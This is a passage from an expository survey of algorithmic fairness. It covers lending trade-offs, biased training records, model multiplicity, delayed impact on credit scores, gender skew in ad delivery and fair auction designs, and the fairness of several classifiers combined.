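A further difficulty is that lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) therefore consider every possible pattern of missing outcomes. They measure the error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' selection rates. If a yes-or-no algorithm is off the frontier under every possible pattern, they can construct a single alternative that reduces errors in both groups without widening the gap, whichever pattern is true. If the data do not rule out that the current algorithm is on the frontier, an auditor needs stronger assumptions, such as that, among people with the same features, those the lender refused would have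 repaid as often as those it approved. Under that assumption, Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate the frontier itself, with a margin of error. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that equalising error rates across groups can limit accuracy. If even the best possible rule gets 20% of one group wrong, any rule with equal error rates must get at least 20% of everyone wrong. The theorem sets no such limit for demographic parity, which equalises selection rates instead, because a rule that selects nobody makes the selection rate zero in every group. Than also shows that a model too simple to capture a subgroup's pattern will serve that subgroup badly however much data it has, a problem that a better model would remove.

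Than's result about limited data is less convincing. It shows that, in the worst case, the expected ratio between two groups' error costs is at least 1/4 even when a perfect rule exists. But a ratio of 1 means equal costs, so this bound alone doesn't show that unfairness is unavoidable.

### When the records are biased

The argument that a rule can't raise profit assumes that the lender measures profit correctly. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick and colleagues (2019) called the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a false notion because researchers usually measure accuracy against biased records. In their experiment, as *How to be fair?* (2024) describes it, they added increasing amounts of two kinds of bias to a dataset: label bias, which records the wrong outcome for some people, and selection bias, which makes the data unrepresentative. They measured each model's performance on the fair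 and the biased versions of the data.

Wick and colleagues found support for their claim about label bias, but acknowledged that under selection bias every fairness method failed except a semi-supervised one, which also learns from people without recorded outcomes. In *How to be fair?*, by contrast, reweighing, which weights each record by its group and outcome, corrected selection bias but not label bias. A developer who knows that the data are biased therefore still has to find out which kind of bias they contain before choosing a method.

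*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It treats the available data as a distorted copy of some ideal distributions, and proves that there are always ideal distributions for which one classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible. The same classifier appears to lose accuracy when tested on the distorted data.

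Suppose the 30 people in B with a recorded repayment chance of 50% would in fact repay 70% of the time. Based on the records, parity at a common approval rate of 70% would reduce profit from 23 to 20, but it would actually raise profit to 26, because each of the 30 extra loans would earn 0.1 instead of losing 0.1. Parity at 40% would still earn only 20, since it would refuse good borrowers in A without lending to any of the 30 people in B. The benefit comes from lending to people whose records understate their chance of repaying, which equal approval rates don't guarantee.

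The biased-records argument shows that a loss on historical data doesn't prove a loss in reality, but it doesn't show that any particular dataset is biased. Dutta and colleagues prove that suitable ideal distributions exist, but not that these describe the actual population. A lender with accurate records would still lose as much as its calculations predict. Someone who relies on the argument therefore needs separate evidence of bias, such as the outcomes of loans to people whom the lender would normally refuse. Dutta and colleagues also derive conditions under which collecting more data can ease the trade-off.

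### When the loss is too small to matter

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in several areas of public policy where agencies must decide who receives limited resources. Their interest began with a Los Angeles project that offered social services to keep people out of jail, where making the model fairer had reduced accuracy surprisingly little. They also found negligible losses in the other settings, regardless of the amount of resources available, the period or the relative size of the protected groups.

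The lending example suggests one way this can happen. Closing the gap costs 3 because the lender has to refuse people with a 0.7 chance of repaying or accept people with a 0.5 chance. If the 30 people in A just above the cutoff had a 0.61 chance and the 30 people in B just below it had a 0.59 chance, each changed decision would cost 0.01, and closing the same 30-point gap would cost 0.3. Parity costs little when many people score close to the cutoff and a lot when the groups' scores are far apart.

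Rodolfa and colleagues' results are good evidence against assuming, without measuring, that fairness greatly reduces accuracy. They don't contradict the Broward County estimates, which came from a different decision and different rules. They also don't settle the question for lenders, because lenders lose money on defaults and a public agency with a fixed number of places doesn't.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

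Jain and colleagues describe model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about particular people. If the models also have different selection-rate gaps, the developer can choose the one with the smallest gap without losing accuracy.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much random choices in training can change a model's selection-rate gap and accuracy. They used three public datasets, on income, employment and mortgages, and three common types of model. For each combination, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample, varying only those random choices. The highest and lowest selection-rate gaps were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage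 data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5 points.

In the United States, a company can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the practice serves a legitimate business goal, but a plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the goal equally well. Companies object that a search for such alternatives might never end. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. After training each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap between groups than the best so far, and multiplies that limit by the largest possible improvement. The developer can stop when the product falls below the cost of training another model divided by the value of reducing the gap.

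In experiments by Hays and colleagues, the expected improvement from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. Training one model cost about $0.00004. Real lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, so training costs more and the models probably vary less. The researchers therefore present their figures as an illustration, not a forecast for industry.

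Choosing the model with the smallest gap can also mislead, because some models look fair only by luck. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give the extreme example of a model that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but would be useless to a lender. They conclude that a court should ask whether an alternative model can reasonably be expected to perform as well on future applicants, with a clearly smaller gap.

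They tested a more sensible search on the Adult data. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples, used separate data to choose the version with the smallest gap, and measured it on a third set of people. On average, the gap fell as the number of models rose, with no loss of utility. The search was less likely to find the best model when there were more candidates, but it could be worthwhile without finding it.

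Laufer and colleagues also ask when a trade-off is mathematically unavoidable. They define a firm's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects how costly false positives are. Suppose group 1 has the higher base rate (BR). A classifier with no gap and at least as much utility exists exactly when the firm's current utility is no higher than:

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

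Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default. In the lending example, λ is about 0.88 and U* is about 0.89, while the lender's current utility is 0.46. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could earn 50.4. If it refused 14 good borrowers in A to reach parity, it would still earn 44.8, nearly twice what the actual lender earns.

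This refutes the common defence that different base rates alone force an accurate firm to accept a gap. But the better classifier in the theorem relies on people's future outcomes, which the lender doesn't know. With only the four scores in the example, the lender can do no better than 20 under parity. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may be unable to reach some of the points their theorem allows. They also prove that deciding whether a better alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly. A firm with full information could still efficiently find an alternative almost as good as the best.

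Model multiplicity shows that the gap in a particular model may be unnecessary, but not that the firm can remove the whole gap without losing profit. The lender in the example already has perfect probabilities, so retraining can't give it an equally profitable model with a smaller gap. The opportunity to reduce the gap by retraining exists because real models are imperfect, and it may shrink as they improve.

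### Costs and gains over time

A loan also affects the borrower's later prospects, and more loans aren't always better for the people who receive them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with a model in which repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If ρ(x) is the repayment probability at score x, the expected change from receiving a loan is:

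Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Here c₊ is the change in a borrower's score from repaying, and c₋, which is negative, is the change from defaulting. A refusal leaves the score unchanged. The effect on a group is the average change across all its members.

As a lender approves a larger share of a group, the group's average score at first rises, because the most reliable applicants gain. It then falls as the lender reaches people who are likely to default. Past some selection rate, the average is lower than if nobody had received a loan. Liu and colleagues assume that lenders are stricter than borrowers' interests require, since a lender usually loses much more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. Under that assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, but one that must satisfy parity can.

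Suppose repaying raises a score by 50 points in the lending example and defaulting lowers it by 60. People with a 0.5 chance of repaying then lose 5 points on average from getting a loan. With the original cutoff, group B's average score rises by 11.2 points. Parity at 70% reduces that gain to 9.7, because about 15 of the 30 extra borrowers default. Parity at 40% leaves B's gain unchanged but reduces A's from 20.7 to 15.6. If a default lowered a score by only 40 points, people with a 0.5 chance of repaying would gain 5 points on average, and parity at 70% would help B.

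The danger from demographic parity is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small. A lender then loses little by making unprofitable loans to that group and would lose much more by refusing profitable applicants from the majority. It therefore raises the small group's selection rate almost to the majority's. Equal opportunity can avoid the harm in some cases where parity causes it, but the reverse also happens. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, if good borrowers in that group already have a better chance of approval than those in the majority.

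Liu and colleagues also find that parity is more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, which fits the argument about biased records. They suggest that a lender could directly maximise the group's average score while limiting its loss of profit. With the 60-point penalty above, that approach would give B no extra loans.

Credit scores are a narrow measure of a borrower's interests. The model leaves out what the borrower does with the money, such as starting a business or keeping a home, and assumes that a refusal does no harm. The model is strong evidence that equal selection rates don't guarantee better long-term results, but it can't show how often parity does harm in practice.

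Later research confirmed that imposing a fairness rule at every round may not produce fair results over the whole period. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer policy can also become better for the decision maker. They compare policies that weight fairness differently, and evaluate each on the population it creates.

Their main theorem concerns applicants at the lender's break-even point. If these applicants cost the lender less, on average, after being accepted than after being rejected, then giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice. Some fairer policy does at least as well for both sides and better for one. The theorem applies to a version of fairness that helps the worse-off group without lowering any group's selection rate. If the policy instead equalises the groups and may refuse more of the advantaged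 group, the theorem also requires the lender's gains from one group to outweigh its losses from the other.

For example, the lender expects to lose 0.01 on an applicant with a 0.59 chance of repaying. If the applicant repays and that chance rises to 0.65, a second loan is worth 0.05. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The expected gain from the second loan is therefore about 0.03, which more than covers the expected loss on the first. Extending the argument to full parity is harder. The lender expects to lose 0.1 on an applicant with a 0.5 chance of repaying. Because only half of such applicants repay, a second loan would have to be worth more than 0.2, which requires the repayment probability to rise above 0.8.

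Valdrighi and colleagues compared the lender's results only after the population had changed, but a real lender would also have to recover its losses on the first round of loans. They tested the theory on Federal Reserve credit data for Black and white borrowers. Policies with a small weight on fairness again did worse than some fairer policy once the lender's decisions had changed people's scores. They used assumed rules to model those changes rather than tracking actual borrowers.

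A gain for the lender doesn't always mean that borrowers benefit. A lender that measures success by accuracy can gain from defaults, because people whose chance of repaying has fallen further are easier to classify correctly. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore check separately whether people's chances of repaying improve. In their model, a lender that slightly loosens its cutoff can help both itself and its new borrowers if the original cutoff was stricter than the point at which loans start to harm borrowers.

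## When algorithms for different purposes compete for the same person

The fairness rules described so far each apply to one decision maker, whose decision is final. In online advertising, however, several advertisers may want the same space on a web page, and the platform shows only one advertisement there at a time. Whether a qualified person sees a job advertisement therefore depends partly on advertisers that aren't offering jobs. Dwork and Ilvento call this arrangement task-competitive composition. A task is a purpose for which someone classifies people, such as choosing who should see a job advertisement, and each task has its own similarity metric.

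### One slot and two fair advertisers

Suppose Nadia and Ruth are equally qualified for a job, so they are at distance 0 under the job metric. The job advertiser bids on each with probability 0.8, which is individually fair. A household-goods advertiser bids on Nadia with probability 0.6, because she has just moved house, and on Ruth with probability 0.1. The two women are 0.5 apart under the household-goods metric, so these bids are individually fair too. The advertisers bid independently, and the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid.

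Nadia sees the job advertisement only if the job advertiser bids and the other advertiser doesn't, so her chance of seeing it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Ruth's chance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The job metric allows no difference between them, yet Ruth is more than twice as likely to see the advertisement.

Dwork and Ilvento judge such systems by multiple task fairness. For every task, two people's chances of that task's outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them under that task's own metric. A large distance between two people under the metric for household goods ads therefore can't justify a difference in their chances of seeing a job ad.

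The result depends on who wins when both advertisers bid:

| Winner of a tie | Nadia's chance of seeing the job | Ruth's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Household goods | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Decided by a coin flip | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Job | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Giving the job advertisement priority solves the problem for Nadia and Ruth. Their chances of seeing the household advertisement become 0.12 and 0.02, which differ by much less than the permitted 0.5. But the same rule could be unfair to two people who are equally interested in furniture but differ in qualifications, because the job advertiser would take more of the better-qualified person's slots.

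### Why no tie-breaking rule is always fair

Dwork and Ilvento prove that this problem can arise for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, meaning that each metric puts some pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. For any tie-breaking rule, including one that uses chance or varies from person to person, there are two classifiers that are individually fair in isolation but violate multiple task fairness when combined.

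The proof is short when one advertiser always wins ties. Let p be the chance that this advertiser bids on a person, and q the chance that the other advertiser does. The other advertisement then appears with chance (1 − p)q. For two people u and v, the difference is:

(1 − p_u)q_u − (1 − p_v)q_v = q_u − q_v + p_v q_v − p_u q_u

If u and v are at distance 0 for the losing advertiser's task, a fair advertiser must give them the same q, and the difference becomes q(p_v − p_u). This is not zero if q is positive and the winning advertiser bids on u and v with different probabilities, which it may do whenever the distance between them is positive under its own metric. For Nadia and Ruth, the difference is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.4.

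The argument also works for people who differ on both tasks. Suppose two candidates are 0.2 apart for the job, and the job advertiser bids on the stronger one with a chance of 0.8 and the weaker one with a chance of 0.6. If the household advertiser bids on them with chances of 0.1 and 0.5, respectively, the stronger candidate sees the job ad with a chance of 0.72 and the weaker with a chance of 0.30, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.42.

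By the formula, the gap can't exceed the sum of the two distances, so competition does little harm between people who are similar for both tasks. When neither advertiser always wins, each loses fewer ties, but Dwork and Ilvento show that some bids can still break the limit.

The theorem proves only that some fair classifiers produce unfair results together, but Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common, in advertising and elsewhere. For example, a school might offer free breakfasts at the same time as an SAT preparation class. Hungry students who qualify for both will probably choose breakfast, so they will attend the class less often than equally able students who ate at home. The school could fix this by handing out breakfasts that students can take to class.

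An advertiser could also exploit the effect. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer that wants to hire men for a technical job. It aggressively advertises a single opening in team management, for which many women qualify, so that those women see that advertisement instead of the one for the technical job. An auditor who checked each advertisement separately could find nothing wrong.

### A job advertisement in 191 countries

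*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) provides the best-known field evidence. Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries. They aimed it at all adults and set the same maximum bid for men and women. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often than women.

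Lambrecht and Tucker tested several explanations. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men (0.167% of views against 0.131%), so the platform was not responding to a lack of interest among women. Women also used Facebook more actively than men. Measures of women's education, employment and legal equality did not explain how many women the advertisement reached in different countries.

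A better explanation is that women cost more to reach. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents, and the difference was especially large for women aged 25 to 44. One reason may be that women are more likely to buy after clicking. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket. An advertiser that sets one maximum bid for everyone will lose more auctions for the more expensive audience. This also fits the finding that the careers website paid almost exactly the same per click for men and women, because it paid only for clicks in auctions it won.

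Smaller US tests on other platforms found a skew in the same direction. On Google's display network, women received 36% of views, men received 51%, and people of unknown gender received the rest. Instagram showed the advertisement 1,560 times to women and 9,595 times to men, although men on Instagram were also more likely to click.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on competition suggestive because they could not see other advertisers' bids or Facebook's algorithm. Their click data indicate that women were no less interested in the ad, but Facebook could still have wrongly predicted that they would be.

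### Separating competition from prediction

A platform's own predictions can skew delivery even if every rival bids the same for everyone. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to rank advertisements:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a job advertiser bids $2 per click and the quality score is zero. If the platform predicts that 1% of men and 0.8% of women will click, the advertisement is worth 0.020 for a man and 0.016 for a woman. It will then win every auction for a man, and lose every auction for a woman, against a rival worth 0.018 for everyone. The result is the same if the platform predicts 1% for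 everyone but the rival is worth 0.018 for men and 0.022 for women.

The two causes need different remedies. Competition can produce unfair results even when every advertiser is fair in isolation, as in the theorem. With prediction, the platform makes one advertiser's effective bids unequal before the auction starts, so an auction that is fair only when bids are fair can't correct the problem.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues found evidence of both causes on Facebook. To isolate competition, they ran identical advertisements to the same audience and varied only the budget. Men made up over 55% of the people reached with very low budgets, but under 45% with high budgets. A larger budget could win more of the expensive auctions to reach women.

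To isolate the effect of prediction, Ali and colleagues kept the target audience and budget the same and changed the ads' content. Bodybuilding ads reached audiences that were over 80% male, and cosmetics ads reached audiences that were over 90% female. Users' reactions might have caused these differences, so the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden image. This is strong evidence that software classified the image and predicted its appeal without waiting for users to react.

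Advertisements for real jobs reached very different audiences even with the same targeting. Those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe only the advertisements they ran.

One objection is that different jobs require different qualifications, which men and women may hold at different rates. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) took account of qualifications and still found a gender skew on Facebook, but none on LinkedIn. The study compared pairs of advertisements for different jobs, run at the same time and aimed at the same audience. Both advertisements in a pair therefore competed against much the same other advertisements, so a difference in who saw them is more likely to come from the platform's predictions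 than from competition.

Recent evidence suggests that the problem has continued. The campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that the ads still reached men and women at different rates, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with a lawyer involved in the case. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

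Outsiders often can't tell how much each cause contributes. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) finds that Meta's delivery algorithm shapes who sees political ads beyond what advertisers intend. But Meta's public archive doesn't disclose prices or users' reactions, which limited how well the study could separate financial incentives from the algorithm's other behaviour.

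### Parity for women that leaves out mothers

A job advertiser whose ads reach too few women could bid more to reach them. Dwork and Ilvento show how this can restore parity between men and women while still excluding a group of women.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. A household-goods advertiser values new mothers so highly that it wins every auction for them. The job advertiser reaches half of everyone else, or 50 men and 30 women. It notices the gap and raises its bids for all women, but not enough to outbid the household-goods advertiser for new mothers. With the higher bids, it wins more auctions for the other 60 women, until it reaches 50 of them.

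| Group | Share reached at first | Share reached after bidding more on women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 50% |
| All women | 30% | 50% |
| Women who are not new mothers | 50% | 83% |
| New mothers | 0% | 0% |

Selection rates for men and women are now equal, and since everyone is equally qualified, equal opportunity holds too. Mothers still never see the job, while fathers are as likely to see it as other men. An employer that checks only gender would conclude it had solved the problem. Dwork and Ilvento warn that repeatedly leaving mothers out could also hold back their careers.

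The subgroup rules described earlier could in principle detect this, but only if the auditor knows who belongs to the subgroup. Employers often lack data on parenthood, and collecting it may be illegal, whereas a household-goods company may legitimately target parents. The problem can also arise without any initial gap between men and women. If the household-goods company wins equal shares of men and women by targeting new parents of either sex, a gender audit of the job advertisement will show parity from the start.

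### Choosing the task at random

Dwork and Ilvento offer a simple remedy called RandomizeThenClassify, which decides which advertiser gets a chance before anyone bids:

1. Take an individually fair classifier for each task.
2. Fix the probability of choosing each task, and use the same probabilities for every person.
3. When a person arrives, draw one task at random using those probabilities.
4. Run only that task's classifier. If the result is positive, show its advertisement. Otherwise, leave the slot empty.

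If a task is drawn with probability r and its classifier gives person u a positive result with probability p_u, then u sees the task's advertisement with probability r × p_u. For two people u and v, these probabilities differ by r × |p_u − p_v|. Because r is at most 1, this difference is never larger than the classifier's own, so it stays within the limit set by the metric.

If the platform is equally likely to draw each task, Nadia and Ruth would each have a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 chance of seeing the job advertisement. Nadia would have a 0.30 chance of seeing the household advertisement, and Ruth a 0.05 chance. The platform can run the method without changing the classifiers, and the advertisers don't need to coordinate or reveal their aims. Each advertiser's ranking of people also stays the same.

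RandomizeThenClassify leaves many slots empty. Nadia saw one of the two advertisements 92% of the time under the original system, and Ruth 82%. Under RandomizeThenClassify, they see one 70% and 45% of the time, so the platform shows them about a third fewer advertisements. The household advertiser loses half its views. Offering the empty slot to the other advertiser would recover the lost views but bring back the unfairness, because it has the same effect as settling ties by a coin flip. Nadia would then have a 56% chance of seeing the job advertisement, and Ruth 76%. Advertisers that know about the random draw could recover some views by bidding on more people, but the job advertiser in this example can't raise its chance of being shown to each person above 50%.

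With more coordination, the losing advertiser could instead adjust its bids to compensate for the winner's. Dwork and Ilvento also give a method for this. For example, if the job advertiser knew the household advertiser's chances, it could keep its chance of bidding on Nadia at 0.8 and cut its chance of bidding on Ruth to about 0.36. Each would then have a 0.32 chance of seeing the job. This is fair to Nadia and Ruth as a pair, but it doesn't improve Nadia's chance.

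*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* similarly suggests that separate auctions for political and commercial advertisements may reduce discriminatory delivery. Separate auctions for job advertisements would stop household-goods companies from outbidding employers for mothers if the platform reserved the same share of each person's ad slots for jobs, but they would not correct biased predictions about who wants which job.

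### Auctions that limit the effect of small differences

Real platforms choose among bids of different sizes, and an ordinary auction can turn a tiny difference in bids into opposite outcomes. Suppose employer A bids $1.01 to show Nadia a job ad and employer B bids $1.00, while for Ruth the amounts are reversed. If the highest bid wins, Nadia always sees A's job and Ruth always sees B's, even though each employer values the two women almost equally. Nadia has good reason to complain if A's job is much worse.

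*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) proposed auctions in which higher bids win more often but not always. In its proportional method, an advertiser whose bid is 60% of the total has a 60% chance of winning. In the example, each employer's chance of winning would differ by only half a percentage point between Nadia and Ruth.

The proportional method works badly when there are many bidders. If one advertiser bids $1.00 and 100 others bid 10 cents each, the top bidder wins only 9% of the time, and the average winning bid is 18 cents. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) proposes an auction that avoids this problem. It starts by giving every advertisement a 100% chance of appearing. Only one can appear, so the auction then reduces the chances until they add up to 100%,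 taking more from low bidders than from high ones. In the basic version, each reduction is inversely proportional to the bid. The top bidder in the example loses 10 percentage points and the others lose 99.9 each, which raises the average winning bid to 91 cents.

Chawla and Jagadeesan prove that this version always achieves at least three quarters of the highest possible social welfare, meaning the total value that advertisers place on the slots they win. This guarantee does not cover the platform's revenue. For fairness, they prove that if every advertiser's bids for two people are within a factor λ of each other, those people's chances of seeing any given advertisement differ by at most 1 − 1/λ². For bids within 10%, the limit is about 17 percentage points. On auction data from Yahoo, the method achieved over 90% of the maximum welfare across a wide range of settings. *Individually-Fair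 Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) extends the approach to pages with several advertising slots.

A major advantage is that the platform doesn't need a similarity metric, because it relies on advertisers to bid similar amounts for similar people. But the guarantee holds only if all advertisers do this, including those with other purposes. It gives little protection to a new mother whom a household-goods company values ten times as highly as an equally qualified colleague. Chawla and colleagues address this by adding fairness rules that cover several categories of advertiser and combine individual fairness with envy-freeness, the idea that nobody should prefer another person's share to their own.

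### Group limits and the platform's revenue

*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) focuses on groups and on the platform's revenue. The platform sets a minimum and maximum share of each advertiser's audience that may come from each type of user. It might require, for example, that women make up 45% to 55% of the people who see a job advertisement. Celis and colleagues prove that the most profitable auction within these limits adjusts each bid to reflect the revenue the platform can expect from it, adds a fixed amount for that advertiser and type of user, and shows the advertisement with the highest total.

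The proof assumes that bids are independent and that the platform knows how they are distributed. Under those conditions, the auction earns at least as much as any other that meets the same limits and gives advertisers no reason to misstate their values. On Yahoo data, Celis and colleagues gave each advertiser even coverage across user types at a cost of less than 5% of the platform's revenue. The limits can also apply to combinations of attributes, which would protect mothers if the platform knew who they were and treated them as a separate type.

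Advertisers can also try to correct the imbalance themselves. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) describes bidding algorithms that guarantee proportional group representation in the long run if the mix of available slots stays stable. Advertisers may not be able to simply run separate campaigns for men and women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the advertisements because its anti-discrimination rules barred employers from targeting one gender.

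### A correction in use at Meta

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees an advertisement by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids during a campaign. The system compares each group's share of the advertisement's views with its share of all advertising views among the eligible audience. If men receive 40% of the advertisement's views but 50% of all advertising views, the variance is 0.1, the total variation distance between the two distributions.

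Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical advertisements, switching the system on for one advertisement in each pair. They showed the two copies to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, so the copies may have faced somewhat different competing advertisements. In all 18 tests of race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But with the system on, each advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it.

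Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but it seems to have much less effect there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black, compared with 55% to 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit. The latter is close to the 60% to 65% without correction.

The system also counts views rather than people. If the targets for men and women were equal, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached. They also tested an approach that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less, so much of the lost reach comes from how Meta designed its correction.

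## When several fair firms judge the same applicant

Lenders or colleges that judge the same applicant for the same purpose can all accept, whereas advertisers with different purposes can displace one another on a person's screen. The applicant usually needs only one acceptance, because a family buys a house with one mortgage and a student enrols at one college. Dwork and Ilvento therefore look at each person's chance of getting at least one acceptance.

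If firm i accepts person u with probability pᵢ(u) and the firms decide independently, that chance is:

x(u) = 1 − (1 − p₁(u)) × (1 − p₂(u)) × … × (1 − pₖ(u))

A set of firms satisfies OR fairness if, for every two people, these overall chances differ by no more than the distance between the two people, measured by the same similarity metric that each firm uses.

### How small differences grow

Suppose two students are 0.10 apart, and every college accepts the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Each college is individually fair.

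| Applications | Weaker student's chance of at least one place | Stronger student's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The gap is widest at six applications and doesn't fall below the permitted 0.10 until the twenty-second. It eventually closes because both chances approach 1. Dwork and Ilvento expect most students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, where the gap in this example is near its peak.

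They prove that the problem can arise for any task with a nontrivial metric, even if everyone applies to the same firms. The proof uses two identical firms. If each accepts u with chance p_u and v with chance p_v, the gap after both decisions is:

(p_u − p_v) × (2 − p_u − p_v)

The second factor is greater than 1 whenever the two chances add up to less than 1. A fair firm may set p_u − p_v equal to the full distance between the two people, and any wider gap then breaks the rule. For the two students, the gap is 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17.

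Dwork and Ilvento also give conditions under which adding a firm preserves OR fairness. The existing firms must together satisfy OR fairness and give everyone at least a one-half chance of being accepted somewhere. The new firm must be individually fair and also give everyone at least a one-half chance of acceptance. For any two people, the new gap between their chances of being accepted somewhere is then at most the old gap times the first person's chance of refusal by the new firm, plus the new firm's gap times the second person's chance of refusal by all the existing firms. Both chances of refusal are at most one half and both gaps are at most the distance between the two people, so the new gap is also at most that distance.

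Stricter firms can sometimes meet the condition together. If three colleges each accept one student with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.5, the students' chances of getting into at least one are 0.78 and 0.88. Both chances are above one half and the gap between them has shrunk slightly, so for these two students the three colleges can count as one safe college.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the lending example, the individually fair approval chances were 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, from the strongest applicants to the weakest. With two such lenders deciding independently, the chances of at least one approval are 1, 0.96, 0.84 and 0.64. No two applicants' chances are further apart than before, although the weakest applicants had less than an even chance at each lender. The gap between the groups' selection rates falls from 14 percentage points to about 8.

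Suppose both lenders become more cautious and cut every applicant's chance of approval by 0.3. Each lender is still individually fair, with the same 14-point gap between groups. But applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, who are 0.2 apart, have chances of 0.51 and 0.19 of being approved by at least one lender, a difference of 0.32. The overall gap between groups rises to about 17 points. Adding a second lender therefore narrows differences when lenders approve generously, but can widen them when lenders are strict.

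People also differ in how many applications they make. Two equally qualified students with a 0.2 chance at every college should have the same prospects, but if one applies to three colleges and the other to eight, their chances of at least one place are 0.49 and 0.83. Dwork and Ilvento say some students apply more widely because they can afford the application fees, get better counselling or have more spare time. A long search for a loan can itself do harm, because repeated credit inquiries may lower the applicant's credit score. Dwork and Ilvento are less worried about tasks with a very large number of decisions, such as advertising, as long as nobody is systematically excluded.

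### When one acceptance is not enough

Some outcomes require more than one acceptance. Suppose a college admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay the tuition, five need a quarter of it covered, and three need all of it covered. The financial aid office is short of money, so it gives each student a full package with the same probability, 0.4. Admissions and financial aid both treat all ten alike, but the two who can pay can enrol with or without aid, while the other eight have only a 40% chance of being able to enrol.

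Whether this is unfair depends on which metric applies to the final outcome. Dwork and Ilvento suggest academic qualification as the metric for enrolment. For buying a home, the right metric might differ from both the one for getting finance and the one for finding a willing seller. Dwork and Ilvento's definition of AND fairness requires that two people's chances of getting every necessary acceptance differ by no more than the distance between them under the outcome metric.

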